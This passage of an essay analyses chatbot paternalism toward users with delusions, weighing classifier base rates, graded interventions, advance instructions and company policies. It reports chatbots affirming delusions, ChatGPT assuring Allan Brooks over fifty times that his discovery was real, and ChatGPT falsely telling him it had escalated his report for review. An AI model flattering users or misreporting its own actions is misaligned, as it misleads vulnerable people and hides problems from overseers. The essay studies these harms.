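The dates in Morrin and colleagues' reports come closest to a natural experiment. Among the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and it also gave ChatGPT memory across conversations. If agreement does harm, we would expect a peak around then. But the survey opened in August 2025, and people tend to report recent troubles, so there might have been a peak anyway. Morrin and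 colleagues also point out that more people were using chatbots. Hospitals could run a better test by comparing admissions before and after a company replaces an agreeable model with a more sceptical one.

A proper trial would be harder to justify, because doctors can't ethically assign patients to a chatbot that confirms their delusions. Mehta and colleagues couldn't run an experiment for the same reason. But doctors could compare two chatbots that both decline, one that states its disagreement and one that only withholds agreement and turns to the patient's feelings. This would not establish that validation does harm, but developers could learn which refusal leaves patients calmer, less convinced of their delusions and more willing to accept help.

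## What evidence of non-voluntariness would be enough?

Even if a trial showed that declining to validate delusions helps deluded users, a company would still have to know which of its users are deluded. The fifth premise is that it can know enough about this and about the harm that validation would do. A company whose chatbot only withholds agreement hardly needs this premise. But a company that locks a man's account or contacts his family needs good evidence that his choice is not voluntary, and it has little evidence except what he types.

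To justify that kind of interference with the Danish man, a company would have needed evidence that the Herd was a delusion rather than an error, a faith or a story, that the delusion explained what he was about to do, that he was unable to weigh the evidence against it, and that serious harm was likely. His messages would have been good evidence for some of these and poor evidence for others.

### Delusion, error, faith or story

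A strange belief by itself is weak evidence that someone is acting non-voluntarily. *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (2026) uses a set of AI models to find delusions in people's spoken diaries and sort them by type. Its religious type covers beliefs about divine authority, supernatural missions, spiritual transformation or demonic forces. That category is reasonable for sorting delusions someone has already identified, but as a test for delusion it would include most prophets and many ordinary churchgoers.

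Psychiatrists judge whether a belief is delusional partly by asking whether the people around the believer share it. A chatbot usually doesn't know who those people are. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, López González describes a young woman who had worked on language models and hoped that a chatbot could digitally resurrect her brother, who had died three years earlier. The same request could come from a grieving engineer who wants a program that imitates her brother's writing, or from someone who thinks her dead brother is answering her.

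Many beliefs also fall between the normal and the delusional. Psychiatrists call these "over-valued ideas", according to a psychiatry resident commenting on *Folie a Machine*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong. People hold them deeply and out of proportion to the evidence. Many private theories of physics probably belong in this category. A soft paternalist has to show that a person's reasoning is impaired, so he should leave such people alone unless he has more evidence than their enthusiasm.

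Fiction can also be mistaken for delusion. Mehta and colleagues told their AI model not to count figurative, hypothetical or joking messages as delusions, and Moore and colleagues went through many rounds of revision to make theirs distinguish role-play from what participants really meant. A user's explanation that he is writing a novel may also be true at first and later stop being true. One of Moore and colleagues' participants began by writing fiction with a chatbot and ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

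### How a belief stands up to questions

Delusions differ from ordinary mistakes in how the person responds to evidence, and a chatbot is in a fairly good position to observe that. It could have asked the Danish man to write down what he expected the market to do, and to check a week later. If the prediction failed, someone with a mistaken theory would probably lose confidence in it, while a deluded man might decide that the Herd had moved prices to test him. A chat log can record how he explained away one failure after another over several weeks, which a doctor would not see in a single interview.

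This test means little if the chatbot has agreed with the user's belief and has not withdrawn that agreement. A user who still believes in the Herd after a chatbot has confirmed it fifty times may be reasoning properly from bad evidence, like the imaginary user in Chandra and colleagues' model.

A user's doubts about his own sanity are not much help either. The man in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* had come to believe over a week that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it. When he asked ChatGPT what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care. He was manic at the time, and doctors soon detained him. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Users building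 up elaborate stories of persecution kept asking whether they were crazy and took each reassurance as proof that they were not.

Judging whether someone can use the evidence in a particular decision is harder still. The doctors who detained the British patient found that he lacked the capacity to consent to admission. Some weeks later, during a voluntary stay in a private hospital, he refused the antipsychotic olanzapine. His mood was still raised and his insight poor when he arrived, but the staff judged that he had the capacity to refuse the drug and stopped prescribing it. They could talk to him every day and had his whole history, and they did not treat poor insight as enough to show that he lacked capacity. A company should not treat a few odd messages as enough either.

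### From the belief to a dangerous choice

People often give their reasons when they write to a chatbot. The Danish man's messages would have shown that he was contacting politicians because of the Herd, so the link between the delusion and the choice was unusually clear. In other cases, a delusion and a risky plan appear together with no clear link. The British patient told ChatGPT that he was confident about leaving his job for a career in music. Plenty of people who have never been manic want to do this, and he may have wanted it for years. His partner could probably have quickly said whether he had. Feinberg conceded that, for all we can know, a drunk or upset person would behave in exactly the same way if he were sober and calm.

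Signs of danger are easier to find. A user may write that he has hardly slept, that he is keeping his ideas from his family, that he is going to the parliament tomorrow or that he has stopped taking his tablets. The company can also see when he writes, and messages at every hour for several days suggest that he isn't sleeping. Stopping medication, or planning to, is perhaps the most useful sign, because it is specific and a doctor has already decided that the person needs the drug.

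All of these signs have innocent explanations. New parents don't sleep, people keep secrets from difficult families, and many patients stop a drug because of its side effects. Several signs together are stronger evidence than any one of them, especially if they are new. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an attempt to collect such signs over time. A model writes short notes about worrying messages, which ChatGPT can consider in later conversations. OpenAI uses the notes only in rare, serious cases and keeps them for a limited time. They currently cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they would probably have missed an elated man who wanted to save Europe. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's tests, and a mistaken note about someone's state of mind could affect how a chatbot answers him in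 an unrelated conversation.

### What the messages leave out

The British patient's doctors had the chat transcript, but much of what they knew came from other sources. His partner and a friend brought him to the emergency department and described the previous week. He had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at one event, and had slept for about five hours over the next six nights. The doctors could hear how fast he was talking and see that he couldn't keep still. They knew he had gambling debts and no psychiatric history, and that a parent had died a few years before. Blood tests helped them rule out other illnesses.

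The transcript had its own gaps. It contained no request for ChatGPT to be so supportive, but the doctors noted that he might have made one in another chat they had not seen. Users also delete conversations, share accounts and use more than one chatbot.

In the Danish case, though, the doctors only learned how grandiose their patient's ideas were when they read the chat log. People may write things to a chatbot that they would not tell a psychiatrist. A company can therefore have excellent evidence of what a user believes, but almost none of how he sounds, how he lived a month ago or what his sister thinks is happening to him.

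### Why most flags would be wrong

A company also has to find the worrying conversations among hundreds of millions of others, and the evidence is weakest at this step. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that figure can be used to work out how weak the evidence is.

Suppose a program called a classifier flags users who seem to show these signs. It flags 90% of affected users (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 99% of all other users (its specificity). Both figures are invented for illustration.

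Out of a million users, 700 would be affected. The classifier would correctly flag 90% of them, or 630 people, and wrongly flag 1% of the other 999,300, or 9,993 people. Only about 6% of its 10,623 flags would be right. A higher specificity helps a great deal, as the next table shows for the same million users.

| Specificity | Affected users flagged | Other users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
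|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% |
| 99.99% | 630 | 100 | 86% |

Applied to 800 million weekly users, the classifier in the top row would wrongly flag about eight million people every week. In a footnote, OpenAI compared this problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. When a disease is that rare, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

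The 0.07% figure deserves the same suspicion, since it also comes from automated analysis. If it is simply the share of users whom OpenAI's system flagged, the system wrongly flagged at most 700 people in a million, but most of its flags could still have been wrong. Suppose that only 200 people in a million were really affected and the system caught 180 of them. Adding 520 wrong flags would bring the total to 0.07%, and almost three-quarters of all the flags would be wrong. The true figure could also be higher than 0.07% if the system missed many people. OpenAI warned that its estimate might change materially as its methods improved.

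In a study published in January 2026, Sharma and colleagues used AI models to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025, and found severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality in 0.076% of them. This doesn't confirm OpenAI's estimate, because they counted conversations rather than people, and their rating depended on what Claude wrote, such as confirming a delusion or making up information. The figure therefore leaves out deluded users whom Claude contradicted, and might include sane users for whom Claude invented facts. They also found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, but this category includes any acute crisis. The AI's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so this counts cases where one rated a conversation "moderate" and the other "severe".

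Test scores for existing classifiers can be misleading for the same reason. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes a program trained to recognise delusion-related posts on Reddit. In the final test, 94% of the posts it flagged were delusion-related. But half of the posts the researchers had collected were delusion-related, whereas very few ChatGPT users have delusions. The published scores imply that the program wrongly flags between 2% and 6% of posts that are unrelated to delusions. If it were equally accurate for people, only 1% to 3% of the ChatGPT users it flagged would have delusions.

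All 19 participants in Moore and colleagues' study showed signs of delusions, yet the researchers' AI model still flagged many messages wrongly. Two of the researchers read all 133 messages it had flagged for violent thoughts and confirmed only 82, although they had set a strict cutoff to avoid false flags. Moore and colleagues recommend using the model only for broad statistics or to choose messages for people to read.

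A classifier's flags are more often correct if a company looks only at users who already give cause for concern. Among people who have written for weeks about a secret mission, perhaps 5% are psychotic or manic. This figure is also invented, but if it were right, about 83% of the first classifier's flags would be correct. So a company should respond differently to a single message than to a month of them.

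A flag that is right 6% of the time can't support the presumption of non-voluntariness. Statistically, Feinberg's man with the axe is probably not acting voluntarily, but most flagged users are in their right minds.

### Stronger proof for more intrusive responses

Whether weak evidence is enough depends on what the company does with it. The classifier with 99% specificity flags about sixteen unaffected people for each affected one. If the chatbot asks everyone flagged how they have been sleeping, those sixteen people answer an unnecessary question, but if the company locks their accounts, they lose their work and records to protect one person. For the benefit to outweigh the harm, the lock would have to help the affected user more than sixteen times as much as it harms each of the others.

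Besides Feinberg's sliding scale for voluntariness, a company needs a sliding scale for its own evidence. The more its response takes away from the user, the stronger that evidence must be. Feinberg provided part of this idea when he wrote that a stronger presumption needs stricter evidence to overturn it. Since a flagged user is probably well, the company must overturn a presumption of voluntariness before it may interfere.

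The evidence needed also depends on the danger and on how intrusive the response is. Mill's official may seize the man at the bridge on very little evidence about what he wants, because the man could die and being stopped delays him by a minute. But an account lock may last for weeks, and a call to the police can't be taken back. The next table matches the evidence to each response, from the mildest to the most intrusive.

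| Response | What an unaffected user would lose | Evidence that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold agreement | A reply that nobody owed him | That the belief lacks support; nothing about the user |
| State disagreement | Nothing, though he may be annoyed | Good evidence against the belief |
| Ask about his sleep, plans and family | A little privacy | One or two signs, such as a sudden sense of mission |
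| Suggest that he see a doctor | Perhaps some dignity | Several signs that last for days |
| End the conversation | His place in whatever he was doing | Signs that the conversation itself is making things worse, after open refusal has failed |
| Lock the account for a short time | His work and every other use | Strong evidence of all four conditions, and a person has read the messages in context |
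| Contact his family or the authorities without his consent | His privacy, and possibly his liberty | Very strong evidence of all four, grave and immediate danger, and no milder response left |

The table omits covert steering because a company never needs it. Any evidence that would justify steering a user away from the Herd without telling him would also justify declining openly, which interferes less.

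A company can contact someone about a user on weaker evidence if the user has agreed beforehand. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults choose a friend or relative for OpenAI to notify if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. The friend or relative has to accept the role. If the system detects a risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and encourages the user to get in touch first. Trained staff then review the case, and the notice leaves out the conversation.

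Because users sign up for OpenAI's contact feature, it isn't paternalism by Dworkin's definition. It doesn't cover delusions, though OpenAI could extend it to them. Even then, people in their first psychotic episode, who made up most of the Vanderbilt cases, would have had little reason to sign up. Users can also remove their contact at any time, so a man who had begun to suspect his brother could remove him just when he needed his brother's help. A user could guard against this by choosing in advance to delay any removal by a week or two.

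### Asking first

Feinberg lets others step in briefly to find out whether a choice is voluntary. Mill's official does this by physically stopping someone at the bridge, and only because there is no time to shout a warning. A chatbot nearly always has time to ask questions. The Danish man's delusions took about four weeks to develop, and in any of those weeks ChatGPT could have asked him how he was sleeping, what he meant to do about the Herd, and whether he had told his girlfriend about it and what she thought. He could have ignored the questions and gone on writing. Asking is therefore much milder than what Mill allows, and a company can justify it on much weaker evidence.

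The answers can change the odds quickly. Suppose affected users are ten times as likely as others to report that they have barely slept for a week and feel wonderful. A flagged user who says so goes from a 6% chance of being affected to about 39%. A second answer with the same weight, such as a plan to hand over his savings to the Herd tomorrow, would bring him to about 86%. The last figure assumes the two answers are independent, which they often won't be; a novelist inventing a manic character, for example, might well give both.

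A chatbot should ask about the user's life rather than the delusion, because asking for more details could help the user build it up. OpenAI's sample reply to a user who thinks that aircraft are stealing their thoughts ends by asking which part frightens them most. The question is kind, but the answer wouldn't reveal whether the user has slept, has stopped any medication or is planning to do something about the aircraft.

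The chatbot should also explain why it is asking. If it collected answers through small talk and the company then used them to lock the user's account, he would have unknowingly supplied evidence against himself. He may also decline to answer. Refusing to discuss his sleep with a chatbot is normal, and if the company treated the refusal as a further sign of illness, he could not object without seeming more ill.

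### Who has to rebut the suspicion

In Feinberg's example, an official tribunal decides whether John Doe's choice is his own. A chatbot user has no tribunal, so the company both raises the suspicion and judges it. The company may lock accounts too quickly because it fears a lawsuit, or too slowly because it fears losing customers.

A user could only prove that he was well by typing, and a deluded man could type nearly all the same things. The Danish man convinced experienced psychiatrists in person while he was still psychotic. A user's denial that he is deluded is therefore weak evidence, but it would be unfair to hold this against the many flagged users who are telling the truth. The burden of proof should stay with the company, as Feinberg decided in *Harm to Self* that it should not fall on Doe. Suspicion should lapse after a while unless new signs renew it. The company should also tell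 the user about any restriction and the reason for it, and take his explanation seriously. If he says he is writing a novel about the Herd, the chatbot can help him with it and watch for requests for politicians' real addresses.

A user who is locked out needs a person to review his case. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a procedure for users who may be planning violence. Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained staff read it in context because the systems may miss what the user intended. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user, or inform the police if there is an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal, but OpenAI reviews the appeals itself. This may be tolerable for violence, since Mill's harm principle applies and the police and courts can correct some mistakes. If a company used the same procedure for delusions, nobody outside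 it would check whether the user was in his right mind.

There may also be too few people to read the flagged chats. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group responsible for millions of ChatGPT messages cannot keep up. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each flagged user would get through 240 in a forty-hour week. Even a perfect classifier would flag 560,000 people a week, enough work for more than 2,300 reviewers. The classifier with 99% specificity would need about 35,000. Companies can't review every suspicion, so they should reserve human review for the few cases in which they are considering a lock or a call, and use milder responses for the rest.

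### A default for everyone

Some people would say that searching for deluded users is a mistake. *Delusion Is Not a Bug*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues that a chatbot does its damage by making an interpretation seem settled before the user can examine it. On this view, a safe chatbot protects people's ability to leave a question open and does not have to diagnose anyone. A company could follow this advice by training its chatbot never to affirm an unsupported belief, whoever the user is. The 70 affected users in a million the classifier missed would then get the same careful reply as the 630 it caught, and the company would make no judgment about anyone's mind.

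This objection is right about withholding agreement and about plain disagreement with a belief that the evidence contradicts. Feinberg accepted universal measures of this mild kind, since he thought the state should keep reminding smokers of the dangers without first finding out which of them had chosen voluntarily. A company that declines to confirm the Herd to anybody doesn't need the fifth premise.

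But the objection does not extend to responses that interfere. A company might lock the account of anyone who wrote about a secret mission for a month. It would have judged nobody individually, but it would have locked out novelists, game designers and some devout people along with the deluded. Feinberg defended the rule about red clothing in the hunting season only because it burdens few voluntary risk-takers, and only lightly. A universal rule relies on evidence about the whole population rather than about each person, so if most of the people it affects are well, that evidence counts against the rule.

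Even a mild default requires some judgment. The chatbot has to work out whether the user is sincere, or it will refuse to help the novelist. It also has to decide which beliefs lack support, which is easy for the Herd and much harder for a woman's belief that God answered her prayer. The chatbot can discuss what the prayer meant to her and what her church teaches without ruling on whether God answered it.

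OpenAI's default covers only ungrounded beliefs that may relate to distress. If OpenAI removed that condition, ChatGPT would also have to stop telling contented users that their horoscopes are accurate, and many of them would mind. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their sense of reality. Nobody owes these users agreement, but a company that withholds it from all of them can no longer cite their impaired judgment as the reason.

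## When the user's choice is voluntary

A company that never confirms the Herd to anyone will also decline to confirm it to people who know exactly what they are asking for. Some of these users are writing fiction, some have heard the doubts and want agreement anyway, and others decided while they were well how a chatbot should treat them and have since become ill. Feinberg's principle gives no reason to interfere with them, so a company needs some other good reason to do more than withhold agreement.

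### Fiction and role-play

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot to write a speech in which a recruiter for a movement called the Herd tells her hero that it has chosen him. The chatbot doesn't affirm this claim by writing the speech, just as an actor who plays a doctor doesn't give medical advice. Having the recruiter recommend a psychiatrist would only spoil the chapter, because the novelist doesn't believe in the Herd and there is no delusion for the chatbot to validate.

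The same is true of someone who plays the hero himself, even for months and with strong feelings, provided that he can still step out of the game. If he asks in his own voice whether there is any reason to think the Herd exists, he no longer wants a line of dialogue. A reply in character would mislead him, and it could do real damage if he had begun to believe in the game, as one of Moore and colleagues' participants did. Some players ask a chatbot in advance never to break character. That request can reasonably cover unneeded reminders that the game is fiction, but not a sincere question, because a player who asks one has already stepped out of the game.

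A story can also have real effects. Many chatbots can now send emails and buy things, so if the novelist's hero writes to a minister, a chatbot with access to her email account might actually send the letter. OpenAI's new Model Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation.

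### Users who know the doubts and want agreement anyway

In a hypothetical case, a retired engineer has his own theory of gravity. Three physicists have told him where it fails, and he can repeat their objections accurately. He sleeps well and risks only the evenings he spends on the theory. He asks a chatbot to stop raising objections and agree with him.

Feinberg considers cases in which a person knows the relevant facts and chooses voluntarily, but wants something that seems bad or perverse to most of us. Arneson quotes his description of one such case as the "litmus test for distinguishing the paternalist from the liberal". Wanting a machine to agree with you is hardly perverse, but many people would find it a little sad, and a liberal must not act on that feeling.

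The engineer is still wrong about gravity, but whether this matters depends on why he wants agreement. Arneson points out that, on Feinberg's principles, a mistake can undermine a desire as well as an action, if the person would lose the desire once he learned the truth. If the engineer wants agreement because he thinks it would show that his theory is sound, he is mistaken, since a chatbot's agreement on request isn't evidence of that. If he knows this and just enjoys hearing his theory taken seriously, no correction would change what he wants.

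In the second situation, the engineer's request is close to a request for role-play, and the chatbot can grant it openly. It can assume the theory is true and work out how the planets would move. The engineer gets what he enjoys, and nobody misleads him. Agreement on demand can't also be an independent opinion, so the chatbot takes nothing from him by declining to present it as one.

The company may refuse even the open performance, just as a boxer may decide not to fight. But if it refuses for the engineer's own good, it treats a competent man as unable to decide how to spend his evenings, which is the disrespect Shiffrin objects to. A person who has valued a delusion through long periods of good health can make the same request with much the same justification. Higher stakes would raise the standard. If the engineer planned to sell his house to build a machine based on the theory, Feinberg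 would want to be surer that he understood the risk, but would let him sell it if he did.

### Instructions from an earlier, healthier self

Ruth and Nora have bipolar disorder, and both are well when they set up their chatbots. Ruth tells hers to contradict her if she starts writing about having special powers. Nora is tired of being asked about her sleep every time she is excited, so she tells hers never to challenge her ideas or her mood. Six months later, both are manic and believe the news is speaking to them. Ruth now orders her chatbot to stop contradicting her, while Nora wants hers to go on as before.

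On Feinberg's view, a person can bind her later self and take risks on its behalf. Arneson gives the example of young people who start smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers tend to regret it. Even so, a soft paternalist can't ban cigarettes to protect their older selves, just as a borrower still owes a debt she has come to think unwise.

On the soft paternalist view, predicting that a person will be grateful later does not justify interfering with their voluntary choice. OpenAI takes a similar position in the passage Mowshowitz extracts. A model may raise consequences that a user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

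Ruth's instruction is the easier one to handle. She was well when she gave it and is ill when she tries to cancel it, so only the instruction is voluntary. The chatbot is in the same position as Odysseus's sailors when he begged them to untie him from the mast. Her advance consent keeps the challenges from being paternalistic, and it can cover whichever responses she chooses, from questions about her sleep to a block on late-night conversations or a message to her sister.

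An advance request also reduces the evidence the company needs. Ruth can name the warning signs herself, such as messages after three in the morning on three nights in a row. The company then only needs to notice those signs, without establishing that she is deluded.

The difficult case is when Ruth is well and changes her mind. She may be awake at three because she has a new baby. Feinberg would let her earlier choice restrict her now, at least within limits. But a debt binds the borrower partly because a lender relied on it, whereas only Ruth has relied on her instruction, so she should be free to cancel it. However, she would use the same words if she were manic, and Feinberg's principle gives a clear answer only once we know whether she is well. The best solution may be to delay the cancellation by a few days, a period she chooses when she sets up the instruction. If she turns out to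 be well, she will have put up with some unwanted questions in the meantime.

Nora's case is much harder because two parts of Feinberg's doctrine conflict. Her reliance on messages from the news is dangerous and far from voluntary, which is a reason to allow interference. But she decided voluntarily that nobody should challenge her, and sovereignty includes the right to accept future risks. The smokers and borrowers who illustrate this right are competent both when they choose and when they face the consequences. Their cases don't show what others should do when someone chose voluntarily but later can't choose voluntarily at all.

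Nora was annoyed by questions on her good days and may not have been thinking about mania when she gave her instruction. Similarly, asking friends never to phone before ten doesn't rule out a call at nine to say your house is on fire. Under Feinberg's variable standard, the instruction has to be highly voluntary, because leaving Nora unchallenged during a manic episode could harm her greatly. The company should at least have asked her, when she gave it, whether she wanted it to apply if she became ill.

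Suppose it did ask, and Nora, who remembered two earlier episodes and the harm they had done her, said yes. Her instruction then resembles Rod Harvey's decision to limit his medication, and a company that overrode it purely for her good would be a hard paternalist. People seem able to knowingly accept a risk that only appears once they have lost their judgment, because they make such decisions whenever they refuse a preventive treatment, though some soft paternalists would disagree. Still, if Nora's life were in danger, Feinberg's extra caution about irreversible harm would make her earlier consent a weak reason not to intervene.

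Nora's instruction has another limit, however voluntary it was. She can waive the protection of having others speak up, so that her chatbot stops asking about her sleep or suggesting a doctor. But this doesn't give her a right to its agreement, since nobody had a duty to agree with her in the first place. The chatbot can follow her instruction fully and still decline to confirm that the news is speaking to her.

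A company should therefore readily accept requests for more challenge but be cautious about accepting requests for less. If it wrongly follows an instruction like Ruth's, she has to answer a few unnecessary questions, but if it wrongly follows one like Nora's, she may lose her job or her savings. Even a user who is already ill should be able to ask for more challenge and get it at once.

According to Brinsa's *Personalization Gave a Delusion Somewhere to Grow*, Michael Lines told ChatGPT that he had bipolar disorder, named his medication and said he feared he was experiencing a delusion. A lawsuit filed in California alleges that GPT-4o instead affirmed that he was Jesus, eventually spoke to him as God, and continued after he had survived an overdose. Lines had not set up an advance instruction, but he was in effect asking for help in testing his own judgment. Brinsa also observes that a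 chatbot's memory can preserve a distorted account of reality from one conversation to the next. An instruction like Ruth's would therefore have to be stored separately from what she writes while she is ill.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI ranks the rules in its Model Spec by who can change them. As Mowshowitz explains, only the Spec itself can set root-level rules. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and even an implicit cue can override weaker guidelines. A rule's rank therefore determines whether someone like Nora can switch it off.

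In October 2025, OpenAI expanded the Spec's section on self-harm to cover potential signs of delusions and mania, according to an announcement by OpenAI's Jason Wolfe quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* reports that models should avoid agreeing with delusions, respond with empathy to signs of distress, and encourage users to turn to people they know and to professionals. That version of the Spec also includes a reply plainly meant as an example of what to avoid, in which the model urges a user who is bursting with energy to "tap into this flow-state" and offers cheap flights to Iceland for the next day.

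In the same version, OpenAI (2025) told its models how to discuss mental health generally. They should not diagnose, dismiss the user or offer unrealistic reassurance. They should also never change the subject or quit the conversation, which rules out one of the more intrusive responses to users who want to talk about their mental health. OpenAI ranked this guidance at user level, so a user such as Nora could in principle have told ChatGPT to stop suggesting doctors. She could not have told it to replace her friends, because OpenAI gave root level to the rule against undermining a user's capacity or desire for relationships with other people.

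By default, OpenAI's models were to answer factual questions from an objective point of view, but to go along with role-play and creative work, such as the novelist's, without imposing that point of view. Users could change this default, so the engineer could apparently ask for a conversation that takes his theory as given. OpenAI also barred models from steering users towards the models' own agenda by concealing facts or selectively emphasising some views, so covertly steering a user away from the Herd would have been hard to reconcile with the Spec.

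Mowshowitz compared the reorganised Spec of October 2026 with its predecessor and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how models should use memories and earlier conversations to understand what a user wants. Mowshowitz adds that this context should not override the details of a request. That rule is sensible for most purposes, but it could defeat Ruth's instruction from six months ago, because the instruction is context and her order to drop it is the current request. A company that wants to honour advance requests would have to prevent the user's latest message from simply replacing them.

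Anthropic relies less on ranked rules, and its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, puts more weight on character and judgment. Its honesty standards apply to sincere assertions, so Claude isn't lying when it plays a part that the user has set up. Users can change some of Claude's defaults. For instance, they can ask it to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, if there are no signs of risk, so Nora's instruction would lapse as she became visibly ill. Anthropic also wants Claude to examine requests to loosen its behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful, and companies should apply that distinction to Nora's instruction and Ruth's.

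When a legal activity endangers only the user, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the user's welfare against their autonomy and generally to err on the side of autonomy. This is a little more paternalistic than the position in *Harm to Self*, since it gives some weight to a competent person's own good even when the choice is voluntary.

### Honesty

A company may not want its product to tell people things it has no reason to think are true. This reason for declining doesn't depend on the user's state of mind, so it applies equally to the engineer, the Danish man and someone who has misread a train timetable. A liberal can easily accept this reason because it restrains only the company's own speech.

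Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues report that ChatGPT reassured Allan Brooks more than fifty times that his mathematical discovery was real. When he asked whether it was just hyping him up, it replied "Not at all". Brooks wanted to know the truth and got a false answer, which would have been just as false if he had been perfectly well.

ChatGPT kept giving Brooks false answers after he had stopped believing in the discovery. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, describes how Brooks tried to report ChatGPT's behaviour to OpenAI through ChatGPT itself. The chatbot told him that it was escalating the conversation for internal review and that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag. Adler, who read more than a million words of the episode, calls these false promises.

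A company can mislead users through a chatbot even if the chatbot can't lie because it doesn't believe that what it says is false. A railway company likewise misleads passengers when it prints the wrong times on a poster. Users take a chatbot's reply to a sincere question as an assertion, and the chatbot company knows that they do.

Companies' selective honesty is a more serious problem for the claim that chatbots decline out of honesty. If a chatbot tells every amateur poet that his work is brilliant and avoids false statements only when a user seems unwell, the company is acting on the user's state of mind. OpenAI's instruction to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs is open to this suspicion because it covers only beliefs that may relate to mental distress. OpenAI could answer that it puts honesty first where false statements do the most harm. But that answer is paternalistic when the person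 at risk is a competent user who wants the false statement. A company that declines for the sake of honesty has to be honest with the poets too, even if that annoys them.

Honesty requires a chatbot not to agree without a basis, to disagree when a user sincerely asks and the evidence is against him, and to take back any earlier agreement that lacked a basis. It does not require the chatbot to volunteer every doubt, and it gives no reason to question the user about his sleep or lock his account. It also allows agreement that is openly a performance, so the chatbot can still agree in that way with the novelist and the engineer.

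### Harm to other people

A user can waive protection only for himself. Suppose a jealous man asks a chatbot whether the different cars parked in his street prove that his wife is unfaithful. If the chatbot agrees and he attacks her, she is harmed by validation she never consented to. This is true whether or not he was ill, had heard the doubts about his belief, or had set the chatbot never to challenge him. Under Mill's principle, the company should not help convince him, and if he makes a credible threat, it may even call the police.

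A liberal has to accept harm to others as a reason to interfere with a voluntary choice, but this reason is easy to apply too broadly, because almost everything people do to themselves burdens someone else. Relatives worry, and hospitals have to be paid for. Defenders of the hunting laws cite the burden on public hospitals and the suffering of hunters who shoot someone. Arneson would want the laws even without these harms, and he doubts that preventing them was ever the main reason for the laws.

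A company that locked the Danish man's account for the sake of his worried family would invite the same doubt, because he had threatened nobody. Most people with delusions never attack anyone, so a delusion alone is poor evidence of danger to others. A threat against a particular person is much better evidence, whether or not the person making it is deluded. If companies could act on anything vaguer, the harm principle would let them do for other people's sake nearly everything that Feinberg says they may not do for the user's own sake.

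### Hard paternalism

Arneson argues for hard paternalism from the fact that people differ in how well they choose, largely because of genes and upbringing they did not pick. For simplicity, he divides them into good choosers and bad choosers. Good choosers gain almost nothing from restrictions, because they would have avoided the bad options anyway. Soft paternalism prevents some of bad choosers' mistakes but not the voluntary ones, and bad choosers tend to be worse off already. Arneson calls a rule that protects every voluntary choice "an ideology of the good choosers", since it helps the wrong people if we care most about those who are badly off.

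This argument is uncomfortable for anyone who would let the engineer have his agreeable chatbot. The engineer has a pension and friends, and he understands what he is getting. A lonelier man who has never been good at weighing advice might make the same request, voluntarily enough to pass Feinberg's test, and lose his savings.

Arneson adds the case of Tom, the "Pouting Young Adult". Tom has lost a job he wanted, or his girlfriend, or just a rabbit that someone else adopted first, and he wants to kill himself to express his disappointment. He isn't ill, and he knows he would get over it. On Feinberg's view, he has a right to go ahead, and it would seem wrong to stop him by force. Arneson thinks this is badly wrong, because being alive is normally a precious opportunity and we have a duty not to throw it away. He thinks even Robinson Crusoe, with nobody else to benefit, would have this duty.

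Many people will share Arneson's reaction to Tom. But if Tom asked a chatbot to agree that his life was worthless, Feinberg would not object to its refusing, because the refusal would leave Tom free to do what he liked. A company therefore doesn't need hard paternalism to justify the refusal. Feinberg and Arneson would disagree only about forcible measures, such as sending the police to Tom's flat.

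Feinberg himself moved slightly towards the hard paternalists. Pope (2003), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, traces the change to the last volume of Feinberg's series on the criminal law (1988), where Feinberg conceded that it was too extreme to give a competent person's own good no weight at all. He still thought that it would rarely, if ever, outweigh liberty, and he called the concession trivial. It probably is trivial for criminal law, where the penalty may be prison, but it is less so for a chatbot. If a competent user has asked a chatbot not to mention doctors and it mentions them once, it has interfered very little with his liberty, so giving even a small weight to his own good might justify the mention.

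Pope would go further, but only if seven conditions all hold. The table below applies them to a company that locks the account of the lonelier man, who has heard the doubts about his theory and is about to spend his savings on it.

| Pope's condition | Does the lock meet it? |
|---|---|
| There is strong evidence that the other six conditions hold | No, because nobody has studied what a lock does to such users |
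| The restriction aims to prevent significant harm | Yes, if he would lose most of his savings |
| The person has little interest, as a matter of autonomy, in doing the restricted thing, or a strong but irrational one | Doubtful, because discussing his own ideas matters to him, and whether that is irrational is the point in dispute |
| No morally preferable and less restrictive alternative would work | Probably not, because the chatbot can withhold agreement and explain why |
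| The restriction is very likely to work | Doubtful, because he can open another chatbot |
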